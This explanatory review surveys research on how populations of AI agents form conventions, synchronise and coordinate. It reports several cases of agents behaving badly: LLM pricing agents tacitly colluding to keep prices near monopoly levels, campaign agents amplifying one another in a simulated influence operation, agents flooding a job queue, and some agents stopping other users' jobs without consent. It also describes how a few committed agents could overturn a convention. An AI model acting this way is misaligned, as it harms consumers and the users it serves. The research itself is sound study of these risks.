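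Ezaki and colleagues then changed only the presentation of the six summary numbers. Setting them out as a table shifted GPT's probabilities by 0.15 on average, though it made no difference for more than half of the states. Adding irrelevant text shifted the probabilities by 0.41, more than the average difference between the original descriptions. The team did not test these variants in a running population, so nobody knows whether changing the layout alone can stop a population from synchronising.

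Ezaki and colleagues also do not know why GPT and Claude gave opposite results. One guess is that a population aligns if its agents tend to move towards a cluster of others, as Kuramoto's clocks do. This fits GPT, which was pulled strongly towards the cluster when given the summary, but pulled weakly or pushed away when given the histograms and the others were tightly clustered. But Claude was pulled towards the cluster with all three descriptions and still failed to align when given the summary. Its response to the summary was shifted by about 38 degrees, as if the cluster were somewhere else. This shift may have prevented alignment, but they have not shown that it did.

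The experiment was also small, with one set of natural speeds and six starting arrangements at each coupling. Still, the opposite results rule out the general claim that summaries help and histograms hurt. A population tested with one description may behave differently after a software update changes the description, even if the model and task stay the same.

### What each agent can observe

In both experiments every agent received information about the whole population, which makes the mathematics simple. Itkin examined what happens when they don't. He fitted formulas to the responses of real models and used them to simulate large populations. When every agent responds to the same overall figure, one average agent can stand in for all of them, with an error that shrinks as the population grows. When agents in the same community receive figures with the same distortion, the error stops shrinking.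 Both results held for twelve of the thirteen sets of responses, which came from five companies' models.

A majority force measured when agents see a complete list of the others' choices may therefore not predict whether agents will agree when they follow separate feeds. Ten thousand agents could form many stable local majorities without reaching overall agreement. On a social network, the recommendation system determines which majority an agent encounters.

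### Knowing one's teammates

Agents with a shared goal can also coordinate by supporting particular agents. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated an influence campaign on a social network of 50 agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. In each of 50 steps, agents received recommended posts and could write their own, comment, re-share or follow other agents.

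The campaign agents worked under three conditions. In the first, they had the same goal but did not know who their teammates were. In the second, their prompts also named the teammates. In the third, they held a private discussion every five steps. Each agent made three recommendations, and a separate program combined them into a ranked list of five strategies for everyone, so this condition had a central coordinator.

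| Average over three runs | Shared goal only | Teammates named | Regular planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Campaign agents' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Overlap in what campaign agents re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Ordinary users' re-shares per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

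Orlando and colleagues conclude that naming the teammates produced nearly as much coordination as planning. Their conclusion holds for how closely the campaign agents supported one another, since planning added almost nothing there, but it holds less well for the campaign's reach. Naming the teammates accounted for less than half of the rise in posts with the hashtag and about three-fifths of the rise in re-shares by ordinary users. Neither condition gave the campaign a more varied audience.

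The first column may be the most surprising, because agents that did not know their teammates still directed 82 percent of their re-shares to them. They had the same instructions and a hashtag that only they knew at the start, so they wrote similar posts and had reason to spread one another's. Much of the coordination thus came from the instructions and hashtag they had in common, and the list of teammates' names strengthened it.

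The agents' stated reasons suggest how they aligned. One agent wanted to re-share a post because it had "already gained engagement from several teammates". This resembles following the majority within the team, since each re-share gives the next agent a reason to add another. However, a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice, and Orlando and colleagues did not hide the earlier re-shares to test whether they influenced the agents.

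Each condition also had only three runs. In the runs where agents had only a shared goal, the proportion of original posts with the hashtag varied so much that the rise to 47 percent could be chance. The differences in how agents directed their re-shares and comments were more consistent. For some other measures, the reported significance comes from comparing individual posts or pairs of agents, which are not independent within a run.

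A person still chose the goal, wrote the instructions and, in the second condition, supplied the names. But nobody told the agents to re-share one another's posts, and they didn't need a private channel to do it. An investigator looking for a plan or secret messages would have found neither, but the pattern of re-shares was public.

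## How repeated pairwise encounters produce shared conventions

The agents in the letter experiment could follow the majority because a program sent them a list of everyone's choices. Agents that meet only one partner at a time have no such list, but they can still settle on a common word. Such a word is a convention, a choice that works only because others make it too. Researchers use the naming game, which the computer scientist Luc Steels introduced in 1995, to study how conventions form.

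### The rules of the game

*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, 2006) reduced the game to a few rules. Each agent keeps a list of names for one object, and all the lists start empty. Each step pairs two random agents, one as speaker and the other as hearer. The speaker sends a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that name, the encounter succeeds and both agents delete all their other names. If not, the encounter fails and the hearer adds the name to its list.

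Here is one possible game between four agents:

| Step | Speaker and hearer | Name sent | Result | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | ka (new) | failure | ka | ka | – | – |
| 2 | C to D | mo (new) | failure | ka | ka | mo | mo |
| 3 | B to C | ka | failure | ka | ka | mo, ka | mo |
| 4 | D to A | mo | failure | ka, mo | ka | mo, ka | mo |
| 5 | C to A | ka | success | ka | ka | ka | mo |
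| 6 | A to D | ka | failure | ka | ka | ka | mo, ka |
| 7 | B to D | ka | success | ka | ka | ka | ka |

At step 5, C had two names and happened to send "ka". If it had sent "mo", then A, C and D would all have had only "mo", and the group would probably have settled on that name.

The population always agrees eventually because, from any state, there is some chance that one agent will speak twice to each of the others and use the same name every time, which would leave everyone with only that name. This is very unlikely in any short stretch of play, but it becomes almost certain if play continues long enough.

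In practice, agreement comes much sooner, and rather suddenly. Among 1,000 agents, only about 3 percent of encounters succeed after 10,000 steps. The agents' lists of names keep growing until they overlap enough that encounters often succeed, and each success then deletes competing names. In larger populations, this change takes up a smaller share of the whole game.

A short calculation shows how much the agents must remember. Let $N$ be the number of agents and $n$ the average number of names on a list. About $N/2$ different names are in circulation, so the chance that a hearer has the name it receives is roughly $2n/N$. A failure adds one name to the total, while a success removes about $2n$. The total stops growing when gains and losses balance:

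$$1\approx\frac{2n}{N}\times 2n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx\frac{\sqrt N}{2}$$

The calculation treats every name as equally widespread, so the factor of one half is approximate, but simulations confirm the square-root scaling. In simulations, the number of encounters needed for agreement also grows as $N^{1.5}$. A population a hundred times as large therefore needs a thousand times as many encounters, or ten times as many per agent, and its agents need lists ten times as long.

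These figures assume that any two agents can meet. Baronchelli (2017) explains in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* that if the agents stand in a ring and meet only their neighbours, the number of encounters needed for agreement grows as $N^3$, because neighbourhoods settle on different names and the borders between them move slowly. In networks where each agent has few neighbours but a short path to everyone else, the number grows as about $N^{1.4}$, and the lists no longer lengthen with the population.

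### Language models play the game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (*Science Advances*, May 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replaced the simple agents with language models. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model.

In each encounter, two agents separately chose one of ten letters, which the program listed in a new random order every time. Each agent's prompt contained the rules of a two-player game, with 100 points for matching and a loss of 50 for not matching, and an instruction to maximise its own points. It also listed the agent's last five encounters, with both players' letters and the points scored. The prompt did not mention a population, so an agent had a reason to match its current partner but none to seek agreement in the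 group.

All four models reached agreement. Three did so within 15 population rounds, and Llama 2 took longer. An agent has one or two encounters per round on average. Llama 3 agents also agreed in groups of 200 and when they had all 26 letters to choose from. The simple naming game, restricted to the same ten names, closely predicted how agreement developed.

Agreement may not depend much on the kind of agent. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) trained populations of neural agents to name objects. After 100,000 encounters per agent, communication succeeded 99 percent of the time in a population of ten and 96 percent in a population of 1,000.

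### A group preference that no agent starts with

Some letters became the convention more often than others, which shouldn't happen if the letters are equally good and the agents have no favourite. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M and asked agents with empty memories to choose thousands of times.

| Model | First choices that were M | Runs in which the group settled on M |
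|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | about 50% | 36 of 40 |

Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. None of the first choices differed significantly from an even split, but a test can miss a small preference, and in the simple naming game even a small preference determines which name the population adopts. The Llama 3 result is therefore the most convincing, because the agents chose M slightly less often at first and still settled on it every time. Claude's result is weak evidence, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time.

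The bias comes from how the agents respond to their histories. After one encounter, Llama 3.1 agents nearly always kept a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, and they treated Q and M almost alike. After two encounters, they treated the two letters differently. Each row below gives a history and the same history with the letters swapped.

| What the agent remembers | Chance of choosing M next | Chance of choosing Q next if the letters are swapped |
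|---|---|---|
| Played M and met Q, then played Q and met M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Played Q and met Q, then played Q and met M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Played Q and met M, then played M and met M | 100% | 99.6% |
| Played M and met M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent that treated the letters alike would have equal figures in each row. The first row, in which the agent has failed twice, accounts for nearly four-fifths of the bias towards M. Averaged over all eight histories, the chance of choosing M is 56.3 percent. M then matches more often, so agents remember more successes with M and choose it even more often. Testing single agents with empty memories cannot detect this bias, because it appears only once they have a history.

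In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, the same group (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) later tested words that matter more than letters. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word for every possible state of an agent's memory, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations. Interaction could strengthen an initial preference, create one or reverse it. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents tended towards "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents towards "his", although single agents had nearly the same preference across all four models.

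Group size also affects which convention wins. Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For every pair of words, the favoured one won more often as the group grew, until it won every time the group agreed. This took two agents for one pair of words and about 10,000 for another. Someone who tested a group of 24 might therefore conclude that either word could win, even though a large population would always choose the same one.

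Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains why chance matters less in large groups. In his model, each agent has a probability $x$ of using a given word. When it hears a word from another agent, it adjusts that probability by a fraction $\alpha$:

$$x_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha y$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the speaker sent the word and 0 if it sent another. Suppose two agents each use "cat" and "dog" with equal probability, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the speaker sends "cat", the hearer's probability of using "cat" rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The hearer is now slightly more likely to send "cat" to the next agent, so the first speaker's chance choice can influence agents it never meets. If agents could send their probabilities instead of a single word, both would stay at 0.50.

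In a small group, a few chance outcomes can decide which convention wins. In a large group, they mostly cancel out, but even a slight bias can decide the winner because it pushes every encounter in the same direction. Tanaka tested this with GPT-4o agents choosing between "cat" and "dog". The winning word varied from run to run with eight agents, but "cat" consistently won with 800.

### How many agents can overturn a convention

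A committed minority is a group of agents that stick to one option whatever the others do. Agents that choose between words can resist such a group better than agents that average, because one mismatch may not outweigh several remembered successes.

Ashery and colleagues measured this resistance by filling every agent's memory with successes for one letter and then adding agents that always played the other. The table shows the smallest number of committed agents that changed the convention.

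| Model | Population | Needed to replace M | Needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With fewer committed agents than this, the population stayed divided. The favoured letter, M, was harder to replace in every model except Claude, and Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without outside pressure. Llama 2's 67 percent is a majority. The Llama 3 row is not strictly comparable with the others because it comes from three runs per setting instead of ten, and its agents remembered three encounters instead of five.

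The model for these tests was an experiment with people. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs tried to give the same name to a pictured face, and earned money if they matched and lost some if they didn't. Once a group had agreed on a name, the experimenters added people who always used a different one.

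In the five groups where these people made up less than 25 percent, an average of 6 percent of the other participants used the new name at the end. In the other five, where they made up 25 to 31 percent, between 72 and 100 percent did. In one matched pair of groups, one extra person made the difference between the new name failing and succeeding.

The two experiments defined success differently, so Claude's 21 percent is not directly comparable to the human figure, though the two look close. Centola and colleagues counted a success when more than half of the ordinary participants had switched, while the language-model experiment required 95 percent of recent encounters to match. The people also behaved as if they remembered 9 to 13 encounters. In Centola and colleagues' theoretical model, shorter memories make a convention easier to overturn, which may partly explain Llama 3's low figures.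 Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal value.

Where the committed agents are placed can matter as much as how many there are. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents using probabilities recorded from the same four models as in the group-size study. In a network where most agents had a few neighbours and some had dozens, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 16 percent when they were placed at random, 3 percent when they held the best-connected positions and 35 percent when they held the worst-connected ones.

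A few agents that keep repeating their choice in well-connected positions could be enough for an attacker to change a convention. Each of their messages would look ordinary, and the attacker would not need to break into any agent or send it hidden instructions. Tests in which every agent can meet every other may make a population seem safer than it is. For Phi-4, the median share of persistent agents needed to replace the favoured word fell from 29 percent under those conditions to 13 percent when each agent had four neighbours, but for Llama 3.1 it rose from 24 to 31 percent.

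### Whether the models already know the game

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) dispute that the conventions arose spontaneously. They point out that the experiment's code contains the naming game's deletion rule, so a match on a letter automatically makes later matches on it more likely. They also argue that the models may have learned from scientific literature in their training data how such games usually end, and may be reproducing that outcome.

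Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the original description of the game, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer correctly predicted the final agreement. The paper's example answer, from GPT-4.1, describes a coordination game but does not identify it as the naming game.

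Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the deletion rule is a standard part of the game and does not make agreement trivial, because pairs that have settled on different letters must still give them up. Later work supports them on this point. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, kept every option available throughout and used a prompt with no reward or stated goal of agreement. Groups of 24 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents still settled on one meaningless label.

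To address the objection that the models were relying on recall, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked several of them whether they were facing one opponent or a population, and they always answered one opponent. A player who believed this and always stuck with the first letter that worked would prevent the group from agreeing, because different pairs start with different letters. The agents must therefore have adapted to the partners they met.

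Neither set of questions settles the matter, because a model's answers about the game need not reveal what determines its moves. A model could also learn in training to repeat what works and switch after a failure, without recalling how any particular game ended. That habit might be enough to produce agreement. Flint Ashery and colleagues say their study would not have a problem if agents inferred from prior knowledge that repeating a success was sensible. The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that agreement is spontaneous.

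The objection that agents are only remembering how such games go is much weaker against collective bias. Knowing that players usually agree would not lead an agent to choose M in particular, and different models favoured different letters. The objection has intermediate force against the committed-minority results. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that agents following a remembered script would have kept the established letter. An agent that understood coordination games might also switch after enough failures, but that understanding would not explain why one committed agent is enough in one population and 16 are needed in another. Someone responsible for a population would have to deal with its conventions wherever the agents' habits came from.

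### What speeds or steers agreement

A designer can help agents agree by fixing the form of their messages. In *SIGN*, Zhang and Woisetschläger (2026) had groups of 12 or 24 Phi-3 Mini agents choose among 12 names. Some agents replied in free text, while others had to put the name in a short template that a program could read. With equal memory, agreement averaged about 0.6 with the template and 0.3 without it, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

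The headline 5.8-fold improvement compares agents that had both the template and a memory with agents that had neither. The template itself roughly doubled agreement, in an experiment with one small model and three runs per setting. It may have helped by letting the program extract a name more reliably. The template was also a convention supplied by people, whereas the OpenAI agents of 2026 devised some of their own conventions.

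Populations that mix models usually adopt the more capable model's convention. Minegishi and colleagues combined a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, with eight agents of each, and filled each agent's memory with a meaningless label assigned to its model. The strongest model's label won most often in all seven families. When only two models competed, the stronger model's label won between 67 and 83 percent of the time. The labels of three similarly sized models from different families won more evenly, at 39, 36 and 25 percent.

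Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to how strongly a model follows the majority in its own memory. If 12 of an agent's 20 remembered labels are the same, a weaker model might use that label about 60 percent of the time and a stronger one much more often. The stronger model's agents therefore repeat their original label for longer while the others waver. The stronger model's agents have no authority over the others and no instruction to persuade them. A company that added a few cheap agents to a system built around a stronger model might see them adopt the stronger model's habits, although the experiment tested only equal numbers of each.

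Which agents can meet affects how quickly they agree and whether they agree at all. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, QwQ-32B agents with four neighbours each took up to 12 times as long to agree as agents that could all meet, while those with 16 neighbours took at most 1.8 times as long. But fewer contacts sometimes helped. Large groups of Llama 3.1 agents that could all meet never agreed on "young" or "old", whereas those with four lasting neighbours always did. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every encounter, the agents no longer agreed, so agreement depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly.

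For GPT-4o, changing which agents were able to meet could change which convention prevailed. In populations of 100,000 agents that could all meet, "she" prevailed over "he" in every run, but when each agent had only four neighbours, "he" prevailed every time.

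## How learning agents adapt to one another over prices and scarce resources

Two sellers in one market have partly opposed interests, unlike two agents in the naming game, who always both want to match. Both sellers earn more when both keep their prices high, but either can earn more for a while by undercutting the other. A pricing program can learn from its own profits by returning to prices that have been profitable. But how profitable a price is depends on the rival's price, and the rival may be learning too. What a program learned last week can be wrong today because the other program has changed.

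### Learning from profits

Q-learning is a simple and popular method for such programs. The program keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation, and after each action it updates one score:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action taken (for a seller, a price), $\pi$ is the profit it brought, and $s'$ is the situation that followed. The term with "max" is the score of the best action in the new situation, so a price's score also reflects what the price leads to later. The discount factor $\delta$ sets how much later profits count, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far a single experience moves the score.

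Suppose a price has a score of 5.00 and earns 0.30, and the best price in the next situation has a score of 5.20. With $\alpha$ = 0.15 and $\delta$ = 0.95, the new score is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04. The program usually picks the price with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random to keep testing alternatives.

A single Q-learning program in an environment with fixed rules is proven to find the best course of action under certain conditions. The proof does not cover two learning programs, because each keeps changing the other's environment. They might never settle, or might settle on behavior that is bad for both, and the only way to find out is to run them.

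### Two sellers that never communicate

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran two such programs against each other in a simulated market. Each chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so it had 3,375 scores to learn. The programs began with no knowledge of the market and exchanged no messages. Nearly all runs continued until neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

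The experimenters measured the outcome by the profit gain:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller at the end of a run. $\pi^N$ is the competitive profit, which each seller earns at prices where neither could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. $\pi^M$ is what each would earn if a monopolist set both prices. If $\pi^N$ were 100 and $\pi^M$ were 150, a profit gain of 0.85 would mean that sellers earned an average of 142.50.

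The average profit gain was 0.85 in the main experiment, and it stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of random testing. Both programs settled on the same constant price in only about a quarter of the runs. In the others, they charged different prices or repeated a cycle of prices.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round and then let both continue. In the next round, the rival cut its own price by about 13 percent from a starting price of 1.78, however large the forced cut had been. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further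 before raising them again. This further drop makes sense as a punishment, since prices that were merely drifting back to a resting point would not fall first.

Two further tests support this reading. Programs without memory cannot respond to a rival's price cut, and they earned little more than the competitive profit. Programs that gave later profits little weight also lost most of the gain, which fell to 0.16 when $\delta$ was 0.35. The coarse list of prices could account for up to 0.12 of that remaining gain.

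Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding and punishing one another, because prices can also be high by mistake. Calvano and colleagues discuss a 2008 experiment in which programs kept prices high even though they had no memory and could not punish anyone, which suggests that they had failed to learn. But looking for punishment could miss some cases in which buyers pay just as much. Language Log's *More on algorithmic culture* quotes theoretical work in which two pricing strategies that contain no threats lead to nearly monopoly prices, and neither seller would gain by switching to another.

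### Whether the effect needs special conditions

The most common objection is that the programs took far too long to learn. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 rounds, or eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open question, but point out that profits began to rise long before learning finished. They also suggest that firms would train their programs in simulation first.

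To test whether training in advance helps, researchers paired trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old partner. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though to a somewhat lower level. Training in advance therefore helps, but newly paired programs would still need many thousands of rounds to adapt to each other.

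A second objection is that the market was unusually simple. The profit gain was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Early laboratory studies almost never found groups of four or more people colluding without talking, though later studies found some. Unequal costs and unpredictable demand lowered the gain only moderately. The effect weakened most when one seller kept entering and leaving at random, which brought the gain below 0.6, made punishments mild, and meant that undercutting was often profitable. Calvano and colleagues tried these complications one at a time, but a real market may have several at once. Their sellers also all used the same learning method.

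### Sellers built on language models

A firm can avoid long training by buying a language model that already works. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two such agents in the same kind of market. They instructed each agent, in plain language, to maximise long-term profit. After every round, each agent saw all the prices and its own sales. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, and did not reveal that the rival was a program.

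The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and how far above depended on a few lines of their instructions. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's. Someone checking either version for signs of collusion would have found nothing suspicious.

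Agents with the first version also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected their prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than a model's own explanation, because the experimenters changed the reasoning and observed the effect. An August 2026 version of their paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, for unequal demand and for sellers that use different pricing agents. These results partly answer the objection about special settings, though the market is still simulated.

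Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar game with three to eight sellers. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Matching alone does not prove collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price in a competitive market. Judging whether the agents colluded also requires knowing how far the shared price was above cost.

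Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing a market. A review in *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several goods and came to specialise in different ones without exchanging messages. It also cites Affonso (2026), in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

It is harder to say how often this happens in real markets. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. They also cite evidence that profit margins grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But a tool that estimates demand more accurately could raise margins without collusion.

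### When acting alike is the problem

Sellers can profit from acting alike, but agents that compete for limited places do badly when they do. Suppose 100 agents want to use a service with 60 places. If each goes independently with probability 0.6, average attendance is 60 and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{100\times0.6\times0.4}\approx4.9$$

More than 60 agents turn up in about 46 percent of rounds, but more than 70 do so in fewer than 2 percent. A designer who wanted to avoid overcrowding could lower each agent's probability of turning up to 0.5. More than 60 would then turn up in fewer than 2 percent of rounds, but about ten places would be empty on average.

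Suppose all 100 agents follow the same fixed rule and have the same information, so either all of them go or none do. If the rule is to go whenever the service was not crowded last time, attendance alternates between 100 and 0 forever. Each agent's reasoning is sensible, but it fails because every other agent reasons the same way.

Most populations lie somewhere between these cases. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of attendance is

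$$\mathrm{Var}(A)=Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

With 100 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 between agents raises the standard deviation from 4.9 to about 16. Similarity that is hard to notice in any two agents can therefore cause large swings in the population. This is also why programmers add random variation to timers. Stock exchanges have trading halts partly because trading programs can all sell on the same signal.

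Copies of one language model are especially likely to act alike. In one experiment Anthropic describes, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave a new branch of their shared code the same name. In another, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

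### The El Farol problem and the minority game

The economist W. Brian Arthur described this kind of situation in 1994, using the example of a bar called El Farol that is pleasant only when it isn't too full. People decide separately whether to go, and no forecast can be right if everyone shares it. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed.

In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the problem into the minority game, in which agents repeatedly choose between two options and those who pick the less popular one win. This is the opposite of the letter experiment, where agents converged by choosing what most others chose.

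Simple agents can do well in such games if their strategies differ. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that attendance stays near capacity when agents use varied, uncorrelated strategies. For example, suppose that 40 of the 100 agents always go, 20 go only after a crowded round, 20 go only after an uncrowded one and 20 never go. Exactly 60 go every time, because the two groups that react to the previous round do so in opposite ways.

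This arrangement uses every place but is unfair, because 40 agents always get one and 20 never do. A 2008 analysis that Mori and Johnson cite predicts the same unfairness among agents that learn from rewards in the El Farol problem, with some attending regularly and others never attending.

### Language models compete for a place

Mori and Johnson tested whether language models would handle the problem better. In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents decided separately whether to request a place when one or two were available. The agents knew the size of the group, the number of places and the attendance in the last five to ten rounds, but could not communicate. Most had a short personality description, such as cautious, optimistic or contrarian.

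The benchmark was a group of agents that each requested a place with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. Four such agents competing for two places would exceed capacity in 31 percent of rounds. The smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, exceeded it in 54 percent, and the larger ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5 percent.

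The scoring explains part of the gap. An agent gained a point for requesting a place when there was room or staying away when it was overcrowded, and otherwise lost one. If exactly two of its three rivals requested places, it lost a point whatever it did. Four independent agents, each caring only about its own points, would settle on requesting a place 65 percent of the time, because at that rate none could gain by changing. They would exceed capacity in about 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as selfish players could under these incentives, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

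Mori and Johnson attribute the overcrowding to agents that reason alike and so make the same choices at the same time. Their measurements give this explanation limited support. When three agents with the same personality competed for one place, the cautious groups exceeded capacity in 25 percent of rounds, the contrarians in 70 percent, the trend-followers in 81 percent and the optimists in 89 percent. Yet the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Three agents that each independently requested the place 80 percent of the time would exceed capacity in 90 percent of rounds, so the optimists may simply have requested it too often.

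The difference between larger and smaller models is also uncertain. The runs differed in personality and in how the experimenters added randomness, as well as in model size, and Mori and Johnson warn that this may have affected the comparison. Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Four agents overload two places only when at least three of them request a place, so an overload rate of 72.5 percent means that the average agent contributed to an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. But 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent experiments with large models belong to a category that averages 21 percent. If the two figures come from the same runs, they cannot both be right.

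That category is one of three that the paper calls tribes. Nearly half of the 154 agents requested a place in about 85 percent of rounds and rarely got one. A quarter seldom asked, and their longest wait averaged 73.5 rounds. The rest asked a little over half the time and did best. The tribes are statistical categories of agents from separate runs, not groups that banded together, and the agents didn't know who the other players were.

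Giving agents different random numbers can spread their choices across resources. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents could complete eight jobs if at least six requested resource A and at least two requested resource B. In some groups all nine agents received the same random number, and in others each received a different one. Both conditions used the same set of numbers. When agents received different numbers, A's share of all requests barely changed, but each group's requests included both resources, and nine of 24 groups completed all eight jobs.

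### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

Random choice works well when places are all alike and users need them equally, but less well when some requests matter more than others. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied such cases with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared a single coordinating agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The team's agents could exchange messages, but each worked for its own user and they shared no goal.

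The 77 scenarios covered four settings. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for merging code before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups placed a joint food order or booking. The table shows results for the two Claude models in the first three settings. The computing and code figures are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time while the clinic also rebooked the patient they displaced.

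| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

In the computing teams, too few agents acted, which is the opposite of the crowded bar problem. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good group result could hide harm to individual users.

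Sending messages did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages (81 percent) than with them (70 percent) in matched runs, although they could still read shared patient notes. In the group orders, an agent almost always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but the request reached that agent's working text in time in only 47 to 67 percent of cases, because agents often placed orders before reading their messages.

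The remedy depended on why the teams had failed. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 percent of the reruns, compared with 46 percent without the block. Letting only one lead agent check out made almost no difference. But for the computing budget, adding an agent to direct the others helped teams of every size. In the clinic, firmer instructions to book patients the same day and act on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 teams' score to 95 percent, above the coordinator's.

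The coordinator had every user's request in one place, so its lead over the teams reflects both better information and the absence of rival loyalties. The clinic teams overtook it while keeping separate agents. Paliskara and colleagues also note that when agents from different owners meet in a shared workspace, there may be nobody who can appoint a leader or write common instructions.

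## How isolated AI agents organised through shared files in 2026

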